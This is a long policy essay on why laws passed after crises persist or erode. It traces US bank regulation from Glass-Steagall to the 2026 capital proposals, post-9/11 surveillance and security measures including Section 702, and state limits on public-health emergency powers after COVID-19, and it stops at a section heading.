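American banks have twice persuaded Congress to loosen major laws passed after financial crises, while airlines seldom persuade it to undo a safety rule. In 1999 Congress repealed the Depression-era ban on combining ordinary banking with securities dealing, and in 2018 it freed about two dozen banks from the strict supervision introduced after the 2008 crisis. Both times regulators also relaxed rules on their own authority, with much less publicity. Banks pay for these rules every year, but the benefit comes only in a crisis that may be decades away.

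### Regulators weakened Glass-Steagall before Congress repealed it

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. In June 1933 Congress passed the Banking Act, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act. It separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which help companies sell shares and bonds. It also created federal deposit insurance.

The act barred a commercial bank from belonging to the same group as a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting securities, but it did not define "principally". In April 1987 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank and a main bank regulator, allowed an affiliate to earn up to 5% of its revenue from such business. The board voted 3–2, against the wishes of its chairman, Paul Volcker. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996, although the act's wording had not changed.

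In 1998 Citicorp, a large commercial bank, merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a big investment bank. The law gave the new company, Citigroup, a few years to sell whatever it could not legally keep. Before that deadline, in November 1999, Congress repealed the ban on such groups by 90 votes to 8 in the Senate and 362 to 57 in the House.

There is only weak evidence for the common claim that the repeal of Glass-Steagall caused the 2008 crisis. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks outside any commercial banking group, and Countrywide was mainly a mortgage lender, so Glass-Steagall would have allowed all three. Citigroup needed a huge rescue, but many of its losses came from mortgage securities that a commercial bank could have held even before the repeal.

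### Dodd-Frank lost ground within eight years

Congress responded to the 2008 crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and required annual stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Its Volcker rule barred banks from trading securities for their own profit. The act also put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision.

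Much of the Dodd-Frank Act had no effect until regulators wrote detailed rules, which gave banks a second chance to resist. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, counts 400 required rules and reports that regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the act's first anniversary. Regulators never adopted some of the rules. Congress had told them to curb bonuses that encourage dangerous risks, in response to cases like Citigroup's, which lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. Regulators drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither set, according to Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*.

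In May 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bill had support from both parties, including 17 senators on the Democratic side. John Coffee, a Columbia University law professor who generally favours strict bank rules, agreed that $50 billion had probably been too low. He thought $250 billion might be too high, because Countrywide's assets were between the two figures when it nearly collapsed.

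Congress let the Fed apply the stricter standards to individual banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019, the Fed nevertheless adopted much lighter requirements for most of them.

### What the Fed concluded about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $209 billion at the end of 2022. Most of its money came from technology companies whose deposits were far above the insurance limit, and it invested much of that money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost about $17 billion in value, roughly as much as the shareholders' stake in the bank. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

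Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw a review by staff who had not supervised the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) published its four main conclusions that April:

- The bank's directors and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable it had become as it grew.
- When supervisors did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.
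- The Fed's response to the 2018 law, together with a shift in its supervisory policy, lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

Barr's review found that the higher requirements under the old rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, but conceded that they "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

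Critics thought even this blamed the 2018 changes too much. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* was sceptical of the case against the law. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, later objected that one board member had produced the review and that the others had not reviewed it before publication. The critics can also point to the design of the stress tests. Under the looser rules, Silicon Valley Bank did not have to take one until 2024, but an earlier test would probably have missed the danger because the Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed very low interest rates.

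The evidence of bad management is strong. Barr called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", according to Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*. But bank supervision exists partly to catch bad managers. The conclusion about supervisors' attitudes may matter most for durability, because a less assertive supervisor can weaken a rule without any change to its text. It is also the hardest conclusion to prove. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog calls the findings on this point both the most interesting and the most nebulous.

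The Fed's choices in 2019 are more to blame than the new threshold, because Congress had left the Fed free to keep stricter standards for a bank this size.

### Why banks want less capital than regulators do

Suppose a bank has $100 in loans and bonds. It financed $92 of this with deposits and $8 with shareholders' money, which is its capital. If the bank loses $5 on bad loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If it loses $9, the capital is gone and the bank cannot repay all its depositors.

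Shareholders may still prefer less capital. A $1 profit is a 12.5% return on $8 of capital but a 25% return on $4, ignoring the interest on the extra deposits. The bank with $4 looks twice as profitable in good years but can survive only half the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to object, so regulators set a capital minimum.

Most minimum capital requirements depend on how risky a bank's assets are. If the requirement is 8% and a mortgage has a risk weight of 50%, a $100 mortgage counts as $50 and needs $4 of capital. A $100 business loan with a weight of 100% needs $8. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, without risk weights, so it constrains a bank that holds too much of something regulators have wrongly classed as safe.

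### A plan to raise capital requirements became a plan to cut them

After 2008, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main economies, agreed on new capital standards known as Basel III. It settled the final part in 2017, but each country has to write its own rules to apply the standards. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed a strict version for every bank with at least $100 billion in assets, as Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* recounts. They estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned against the proposal, including in television advertisements, and regulators never adopted it.

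On 19 March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement that would cut capital requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 4.8% cut would mean that a bank that must now hold $10 for every $100 of risk-weighted assets would have to hold about $9.50. Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, led the effort. She argued that the first reforms after the crisis were necessary but that some requirements on low-risk lending had become excessive. The Fed's board voted 6–1 for the package, with Barr against.

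One part of the package would tighten the rules by making large regional banks count most unrealised losses on available-for-sale securities against their capital, with the change phased in over five years, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*. This is a direct lesson from Silicon Valley Bank, but the change would not have covered most of that bank's bonds, which were in a different accounting category. All of these changes were still proposals in June 2026, when the law firm Holland & Knight described them in *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

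In November 2025 regulators lowered the extra leverage ratio requirement for the largest banks, with effect from April 2026. They argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding safe government bonds.

The consumer bureau still exists in law, but it has been weakened more than the capital rules. Congress had arranged for the Fed to fund it so that legislators could not cut its money through the annual budget. But in 2018 Congress exempted smaller banks from some of the bureau's rules and overturned its policy on car loans, and Coffee was already calling it "a weak and muted agency". In 2025 Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long court fight.

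### Ten booms and a sine curve

In *Regulatory Cycles* (2018), International Monetary Fund economist Jihad Dagher tested whether this pattern is common. He compared ten famous financial booms and crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the Spanish housing crash after 2007, and used historians' accounts to judge whether governments were loosening or tightening laws, enforcement and supervision at each stage.

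In almost every case, governments loosened controls during the boom and tightened them after the crash. After the South Sea Bubble, Parliament banned new joint-stock companies that lacked official approval. The ban lasted about a century, until lobbyists won its repeal in 1825, at the height of the next great bubble. Sweden in the 1990s fits the pattern least because, although it had deregulated its banks, supervision did not weaken during the boom. Dagher attributes this to good government and low corruption.

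Dagher suggests that such a cycle can occur without corruption, because even honest politicians who share investors' optimism will think the danger has passed and see little reason to keep costly rules.

Dagher chose his cases because they ended in spectacular crashes, so his study cannot show how often governments loosen bank rules without a crisis following. He also warns that regulation is hard to measure. In Ireland, for example, spending on regulatory staff rose during the boom even as the government openly promoted light-touch regulation.

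*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) calls this cycle a "regulatory sine curve" and explains it with Olson's argument that small, organised groups have more political influence than large, scattered ones. After a crash, angry voters briefly overcome the banks' advantage. Officials then apply the reforms half-heartedly, enforcement weakens and eventually Congress cuts the law back. Rules against risky lending are especially likely to be loosened because easy credit is popular. Even investors' usual representatives, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the banks if stricter rules threaten lending and jobs, Coffee notes.

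The failure of Silicon Valley Bank does not fit well with either writer's account, because a bank crash should have led to tougher rules. Barr proposed such rules in 2023, but the proposal failed. Dagher's statistical work may explain why. Using World Bank surveys of bank regulation, he found that governments tightened rules more when a crisis had cost the public more money. In 2023 the deposit-insurance fund, which banks finance, bore the losses, so voters had no large bailout to be angry about.

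### Should crisis laws expire?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the bigger problem is that bad crisis laws last too long. She argues that legislators have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals already prepared for a different problem. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. She says its rules on company boards and auditors had little research behind them and did not help financial firms withstand the crisis of 2007–2009.

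Mistakes in laws passed after a crisis are hard to correct. Congress took decades to repeal Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking, although by then there was wide agreement about its problems, and eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley. Romano calls the result a "one-way regulatory ratchet" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. She wants crisis laws to include a sunset clause and a required review, and regulators to have the power to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) describes the aim as allowing a second look once the urgency has passed.

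Coffee accepts that reform laws often contain flaws, but says legislators and regulators usually remove them quickly later in the cycle. He thinks good rules are in more danger than bad ones. The public can defeat the banks only during a crisis, he argues, so delaying reform until calmer times would let the banks regain control first. The same reasoning counts against sunset clauses, because a law would come up for renewal after its supporters had stopped paying attention.

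Romano and Coffee can both cite Glass-Steagall because Romano looks at the statute, which kept its ban for 66 years, while Coffee also looks at what regulators allowed, which began to change after 54 years. Dodd-Frank has followed the same course faster. Most of its text is still law, as Romano would expect, but regulators have relaxed many of the rules written under it, as Coffee would expect.

The 2018 law was close to the kind of review Romano wants, and it offers some support for both Romano's and Coffee's views. Congress corrected a threshold that even Coffee thought too low, but it raised the figure fivefold, and five years later a bank in the newly exempt range collapsed. A required review gives legislators a chance to fix mistakes, but banks will usually be better prepared for it than anyone else involved.

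### Britain built a softer wall and soon began to lower it

Britain adopted a milder version of Glass-Steagall after the government rescued two of the country's largest banks in 2008. Under a 2013 law, in force since January 2019, a bank with more than £25 billion of deposits from households and small businesses must keep them in a separate company. That company has its own board and capital and cannot do most investment banking, although its parent group may also own an investment bank.

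This ring-fence began to loosen within a few years. In March 2023 HSBC bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1, and the government exempted it from some of the ring-fencing rules to make the rescue work. In February 2025 the threshold rose to £35 billion, and groups with little investment banking became exempt. That April the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked for the ring-fence to be abolished. The government announced a review in July 2025, while Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, defended the policy.

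Coffee argued in 2018 that Europe keeps its bank rules longer because no single party can win control of the whole European Union, whereas one American party can control both Congress and the White House. Britain also tends to have one-party governments, but a change of party cannot explain its higher threshold, which a Conservative government proposed and a Labour one put into law. The EU has also become less exceptional since Coffee wrote. It has twice postponed its Basel rules on trading risk, now until January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face stricter rules than American banks do.

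### What survived, and who wanted to keep it

Only measures from 1933 have had to survive both American cycles. The later ones have been through the first downswing.

| Measure | Adopted | What happened next | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit insurance | 1933 | Limit rose from $2,500 to $250,000 | Grew |
| Separation of commercial and investment banking | 1933 | Fed loosened it from 1987; Congress repealed most of it in 1999 | Faded, then reversed |
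| Stricter supervision from $50 billion | 2010 | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 | Reversed for most banks in between |
| Volcker rule | 2010 | Congress exempted small banks; regulators relaxed the tests for trading | Faded |
| Stress tests | 2010 | Fewer banks take them; Fed softened the method in 2026 | Faded, but still in use |
| Central clearing of derivatives | 2010 | Regulators moved to extend it to government bonds | Grew |

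Deposit insurance has the most supporters. Nearly every household with a bank account benefits, and small banks value it because their customers do not have to move to a bigger bank for safety. The coverage limit has risen about four times as fast as prices since 1934. But insurance is not mainly a restraint on banks, and it creates a need for restraints because it lets banks take risks with other people's money.

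Central clearing applies to derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Two banks deal through a clearing house, which collects collateral from both and pays if one fails. As more banks take part, more of their positions cancel out and each bank needs less collateral. A bank that left would have to deal separately with firms that had stayed, so even a bank that disliked the original rule now has reasons to keep using the system.

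Banks have fought more over how the Fed runs stress tests than over whether it should run them. Their trade groups sued in December 2024 to make the Fed open its models and scenarios to public comment. On 30 September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to invite comment on them every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a test shows losses of 3% one year and 5% the next, the bank's capital requirement will reflect 4%. The Federal Reserve (2026) says the changes make the tests more accountable and the requirements less volatile. They may also make the tests easier to pass, because a bank that knows the model can choose assets that do well in it.

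Some international arrangements have lasted too. Chatham House, a British think tank, points to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, and to a scoring system that automatically requires the world's most important banks to hold extra capital. An automatic requirement is harder to ignore than a supervisor's warning, but regulators can still change the formula, as the American proposals of March 2026 would.

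Capital requirements have no comparable group of users to defend them. A bank that holds more capital than its rivals earns a lower return on it in every good year, and most of the people the extra capital protects will never know how close they came to needing it.

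## Why did security measures adopted after 9/11 persist and grow?

Most of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 enlarged the power of the state. Congress let the president start a new kind of war, widened surveillance, put federal officers in charge of airport searches and created a large new department. Bank and reactor rules restrain companies, which lobby against them. The measures adopted after 9/11 mostly restrain travellers, who are unorganised, and foreigners, who cannot vote, and many companies earn money from these measures. An attack by an AI system could also lead to an expansion of state power.

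### A war authorisation without a named enemy

On 14 September 2001 Congress authorised the president to use force against anyone he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those responsible. Representative Barbara Lee cast the only vote against it in either chamber. According to *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, it is the only American force authorisation without a named enemy, region, time limit or list of permitted operations.

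Presidents have used that freedom widely. Barack Obama relied on the authorisation to fight Islamic State, a group that did not exist in 2001 (The Washington Times, 2025). Bomboy (2026), in *Looking Back*, counts dozens of uses in the Middle East, Africa, South Asia and elsewhere. The authorisation has no expiry date, so Congress has never had to renew it. It also has no separate budget, because the money comes through defence spending.

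In December 2025 Congress repealed two other authorisations, passed in 1991 and 2002 for wars against Iraq. Even that took six years from the first House vote, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *Repeal the 1991 and 2002 Gulf and Iraq War Authorizations* supported the change because those laws were "vestigial", and noted that every administration since George W. Bush's has relied on the 2001 authorisation. Congress has often repealed wartime laws once a war ended, but the war fought under the 2001 authorisation has no obvious end because the list of groups it targets keeps changing.

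### Most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers became permanent

Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks. It let investigators tap phones and obtain records more easily, and Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates, which it then extended several times.

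One of those two, Section 215, let the government demand business records. From 2006 a secret court order under it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what the callers said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. Seven months later a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

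Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the agency could request those connected to a suspect. It gave up even this narrower programme in early 2019, after technical faults had repeatedly given it records it had no right to see. The privacy board found that the programme had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Supporters of the phone-records power had little left to defend by 2020, because the NSA had already stopped using it. Section 215 lapsed that March while Congress argued about reforms, and an attempt to revive it collapsed in May after President Trump threatened a veto.

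### Section 702 expired in June 2026, but the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American communications companies hand over the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year, so the agencies do not need a separate order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the law grew out of surveillance that the Bush administration began after 9/11 without the court's approval. Congress first authorised similar surveillance for 180 days in 2007, then passed Section 702 in 2008. It renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new expiry date.

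Under the 2024 renewal of the law, FBI staff need approval before they search the collected messages for information about an American. But Congress also added drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may gather intelligence, and let the government demand help from many more companies with access to communications equipment. Goitein (2026), a critic at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the new definition of who must help covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

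The number of foreign targets rose from 129,080 in 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*) to 349,823 in 2025, according to ODNI (2026), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. FBI searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The actual fall may be smaller, because the surveillance court reportedly found that analysts had used filters to reach Americans' messages without recording the searches.

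Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, but some Republicans and most Democrats objected to warrantless searches of Americans' messages. Early on 17 April, the House blocked a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress then agreed to a ten-day extension instead.

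On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill had no warrant requirement, and House leaders had attached a ban on a government digital currency, even though the Senate's Republican leader had already ruled out such a ban (KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026)). The next day Congress passed a second short extension, until 12 June.

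By June legislators were also fighting over who should run the intelligence agencies. Democrats refused to support another extension of Section 702 while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence. The House rejected the extension 198 to 218 on 11 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and Section 702 expired the next day. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats had thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused the nomination of Jay Clayton, who later replaced Pulte.

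The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law lets existing court orders run until they expire. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November Clayton told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Legislators probably found the lapse easier to accept because voting against an extension did not stop collection.

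After Democrats won the November elections, supporters of Section 702 wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, who expected "a very different 702" to pass if they waited. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal. The government kept using the power after the text of Section 702 expired, whereas laws usually lose force while their text survives.

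### The TSA and the Department of Homeland Security

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001 to take over airport screening from private contractors. The agency's job grew as new plots emerged. Richard Reid tried to blow up an airliner with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, and by 2006 the TSA required all passengers to take off their shoes. That August, British police uncovered a plot to use liquid explosives, which led to limits on liquids. After a passenger failed to detonate a bomb in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009, the TSA sped up the installation of body scanners. Its budget rose from about $5 billion in 2003 to more than $10 billion in 2024, faster than inflation.

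The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, opened in 2003 with about 180,000 staff from 22 agencies and a budget of less than $40 billion. By 2024 it had more than 250,000 staff and a budget of over $100 billion, including disaster relief. In July 2025 Congress gave it about $165 billion more to spend over several years, mostly on border security and immigration enforcement. Congress created the department in response to terrorism, but later governments also used it for other purposes, so its growth is poor evidence of continuing concern about terrorism.

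### Who gets the blame for the next attack?

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. American airports screen about 900 million passengers a year, so dropping a one-minute check would save 15 million hours, but few passengers would thank an official for saving them a minute. If an attacker later got through, investigators would ask why the official had dropped the check, even if it would have missed the weapon.

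In March 2013 the TSA's head, John Pistole, announced that passengers would be allowed to carry small pocketknives again. Locked cockpit doors had made knives much less useful to hijackers, and he wanted screeners to concentrate on explosives. Flight attendants, airlines and many legislators objected, and he dropped the plan three months later.

Intelligence officials appeal to the same fear. In November 2026 three of them warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would put lives at risk, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Outsiders have trouble checking such warnings because the evidence is secret. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, but how often officials use the information doesn't show what they would miss without it. The surveillance court's critical ruling of March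 2026 was still secret in late October, six weeks after the legal deadline for its release. Even the published figures have not settled the argument, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

Secrecy also hides costs. The government publishes a total for national intelligence, $76.5 billion in 2024, but not the cost of each surveillance programme. The phone-records programme lost support only after Snowden exposed it and official reviews let legislators compare its results with its costs and its intrusions on privacy.

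The new agencies also created groups with reasons to defend them. The TSA employs about 50,000 screeners, many of whom belong to a union, and buys scanners from contractors. The Department of Homeland Security pays security grants to every state, so a cut would affect every senator's voters. Since 2013 Congress has used part of the security fee on airline tickets to reduce the federal deficit, which gives it a reason to keep the fee regardless of how well the screening works.

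### Did expiry dates make a difference?

Expiry dates were supposed to make Congress reconsider emergency powers, but they also gave the agencies regular chances to ask for more. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary powers permanent in the 2006 renewal, and it widened Section 702 when renewing it in 2024. The better-organised side in renewals of security laws has usually been the government, whereas in the renewal of a banking law it would be the banks.

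Still, the only measures in this table that Congress has ended had expiry dates.

| Measure | Expiry date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 force authorisation | None | Grew |
| Patriot Act, 14 of the 16 temporary provisions | Removed in 2006 | Lasted |
| Patriot Act, Section 215 | Several, the last in March 2020 | Reversed |
| Section 702 | Several, the last in June 2026 | Grew, then reversed in law; collection continues |
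| TSA | None | Grew |
| Department of Homeland Security | None | Grew |
| Chemical-plant security rules | Several, the last in July 2023 | Reversed |
| Compulsory shoe removal | None | Reversed by the department in July 2025 |

If a security measure has an expiry date, opponents can end it by blocking its renewal. The 2001 force authorisation has no expiry date, so its opponents must pass a repeal. Their latest repeal bill went to a House committee in December 2025, according to Legilist's *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025).

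### Chemical plants and shoes

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) restrained the chemical industry. Congress authorised them in 2006 because terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a plant. About 3,200 high-risk sites had to adopt security plans, which federal inspectors checked, and the government screened people with access to sensitive areas against its terrorist watch list.

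In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension without a formal vote, which requires every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The programme expired on 28 July, and Congress did not restore it in the next two years. The main chemical-industry association wanted to keep the rules, so lobbying doesn't explain why the programme expired.

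CFATS lapsed even though fear of blame should have protected it. The programme was obscure and terrorists had not carried out a major attack on an American chemical plant, so most voters would never learn that it had lapsed. Senate leaders could have overcome Paul's objection with several days of debate, but they did not spend the time.

The shoe rule affected nearly everyone who flew. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended it on 8 July 2025, saying that better screening technology had made it unnecessary. She did not need Congress's approval. Passengers in the TSA's PreCheck scheme had been keeping their shoes on since 2011, which made the change look less risky. No organised group had a reason to defend the rule comparable to flight attendants' fear of knives in the cabin, and Noem could take credit for a change that travellers noticed immediately.

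### Did the measures save enough lives to justify their cost?

In a 2008 paper, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated how much two aviation security measures cost per life saved. They assumed that, without the new measures, an attack on the scale of 9/11 would kill about 3,000 people every ten years, or 300 a year. They credited hardened cockpit doors with preventing a sixth of those deaths, or 50 a year. The doors cost about $40 million a year, or $800,000 per life saved. Air marshals, the armed officers who ride on a small share of flights, cost about $900 million a year and prevented an estimated five deaths a year, or $180 million per life saved. American regulators normally accept between $1 million and $10 million per life saved.

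Mueller and Stewart chose these percentages by judgement, since nobody can measure them. But air marshals would have to be 18 times as effective as they assumed to reach even $10 million per life saved, so the ranking could hold despite large errors. Their estimate for doors leaves out the danger that a pilot could lock the other out of the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot did this to his captain and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard, as many as Mueller and Stewart expected cockpit doors to save in the United States in three years.

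Their 2011 book, *Terror, Security, and Money*, applied similar reasoning to domestic security as a whole. Annual spending was about $75 billion higher than before 9/11. They assumed that the extra money prevented 45% of the losses from terrorism, and that a bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010 would cause $100 million in damage. Each such attack would then justify $45 million of spending, so the country would have to face 1,667 of them a year, more than four a day, to justify the full $75 billion. If each attack cost $200 billion instead, one about every 14 months would be enough.

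Defenders of the spending reply that counting plots cannot measure deterrence. Someone who decides not to attack an airport leaves no evidence, so a small number of known plots could mean either that few people want to attack or that security discourages them. Mueller and Stewart's method partly answers this, because the four attacks a day needed to justify the spending include any that the extra security deters. Whether that rate is believable is a matter of judgment. The method is less useful for nuclear terrorism, where a very small probability multiplied by an enormous loss could justify almost any budget.

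In 2015 a leaked government report showed that undercover testers had carried fake weapons and explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screening that misses most weapons may still deter people who overestimate it, though some of them may attack a train or a concert instead. Such tests therefore can't show how many attacks screening prevents. This uncertainty helps the programmes survive, because critics cannot show that a cut would be safe and defenders can cite every year without an attack as a success.

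## Why did COVID-19 provoke limits on public-health authority?

After COVID-19, at least 25 American states passed laws reducing the emergency powers of governors or health officials, which limits what they can do in the next epidemic. By contrast, Congress seldom took back the new emergency powers it gave the government after the attacks of 2001.

### What the states changed

*Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (Platt, Moran-McCabe et al., 2023) is the best survey of these laws. It covers state bills on emergency health authority introduced between 1 January 2021 and 20 May 2022. Legislators introduced 1,531 such bills and enacted 191. According to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023), where Platt and colleagues worked, 65 of the new laws, in 25 states, limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health. Thirty laws stopped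 cities and counties from taking their own emergency measures.

The figure of 65 is a better measure of the backlash than 191, which includes laws that expanded authority. But both figures count a law that shortens an emergency by a few weeks the same as one that forbids a measure altogether. The Network for Public Health Law (2022), which helped with the survey, sorted 185 of the laws by subject and found 61 on emergency orders, 60 on vaccines and 10 on masks. A law about COVID-19 vaccines may not matter in the next epidemic, but a limit on emergency orders usually applies to any disease.

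Some states capped how long an emergency can last, and others let the legislature end it or restricted what an order may contain. Kansas let counties adopt weaker rules than the governor's, and North Dakota required elected officials to approve a health officer's emergency actions, according to The Nation's Health. Pennsylvania's limit is among the hardest to undo because it is a constitutional amendment, which voters narrowly approved in May 2021. Under the amendment, a disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Previously, the limit was 90 days, and the governor could renew a declaration alone.

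### The Supreme Court blocked the workplace rule

In November 2021 the Biden administration told employers with at least 100 workers to make sure their staff were vaccinated or took weekly tests. The rule would have covered about 84 million people. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it 6–3. The majority reasoned that Congress had let the workplace-safety agency regulate dangers at work, but people could catch COVID-19 almost anywhere. The administration withdrew the rule less than two weeks later.

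On the same day, the court voted 5–4 to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take federal money. It also left in place the states' power to require vaccination, which it had upheld in 1905. But the decision on workplaces will probably outlast the dispute over COVID-19, because a future administration that wants a similar rule would need Congress to pass a clearer law or the court to change its mind.

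### School vaccine rules kept their text and lost some force

Every state still requires children to have certain vaccinations before starting school, but recent state policy changes have generally made non-medical exemptions easier to get, according to KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026). Texas, for example, made its exemption forms easier to obtain in 2025.

Florida came closest to ending its vaccine requirements. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that he wanted to end all of them. Bills to widen exemptions passed the state Senate but failed in the House, whose Republican speaker worried about children going to school without vaccines that had worked for decades. KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida* links the failure partly to Republicans' caution before the November elections, and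 cites a 2025 poll in which 81% of American parents supported school requirements.

Florida's health department can repeal the requirements for four vaccines, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, without the legislature because they are set by agency rule. It was still pursuing that repeal in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida drops bid to widen school vaccine exemptions*. The requirements for measles and polio vaccines are harder to remove because they are written into law, which only the legislature can change.

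Vaccination has fallen in Florida even though the requirements have not changed. The share of kindergarteners with all their required vaccinations dropped from 93.3% in 2020 to 88.9% in 2025–26, according to WLRN's *Florida's surgeon general wanted to repeal vaccine mandates* (2026), so the share without them rose by about two-thirds. Measles can spread once coverage drops below about 95%, and Florida had recorded 155 cases by August 2026, compared with seven in all of 2025.

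West Virginia has remained stricter. *West Virginia Schools Reject Religious Vaccine Exemptions* (Bodden, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine, reports that the state's public schools are refusing religious exemptions in 2026–27. In January 2025, the governor had ordered officials to accept them.

The federal government has also turned against some of its own vaccine recommendations. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC dropped five vaccines from the childhood list, but a federal judge halted the change in March. In August President Trump backed the shorter list and called for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots. KSAT's *Despite federal efforts to drop vaccine recommendations, Texas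 requirements unchanged* (2026) notes that the federal recommendations are only guidelines for the states. More states are now separating their own rules from the CDC's advice, so changes in Washington affect them less.

### Republicans lost trust first

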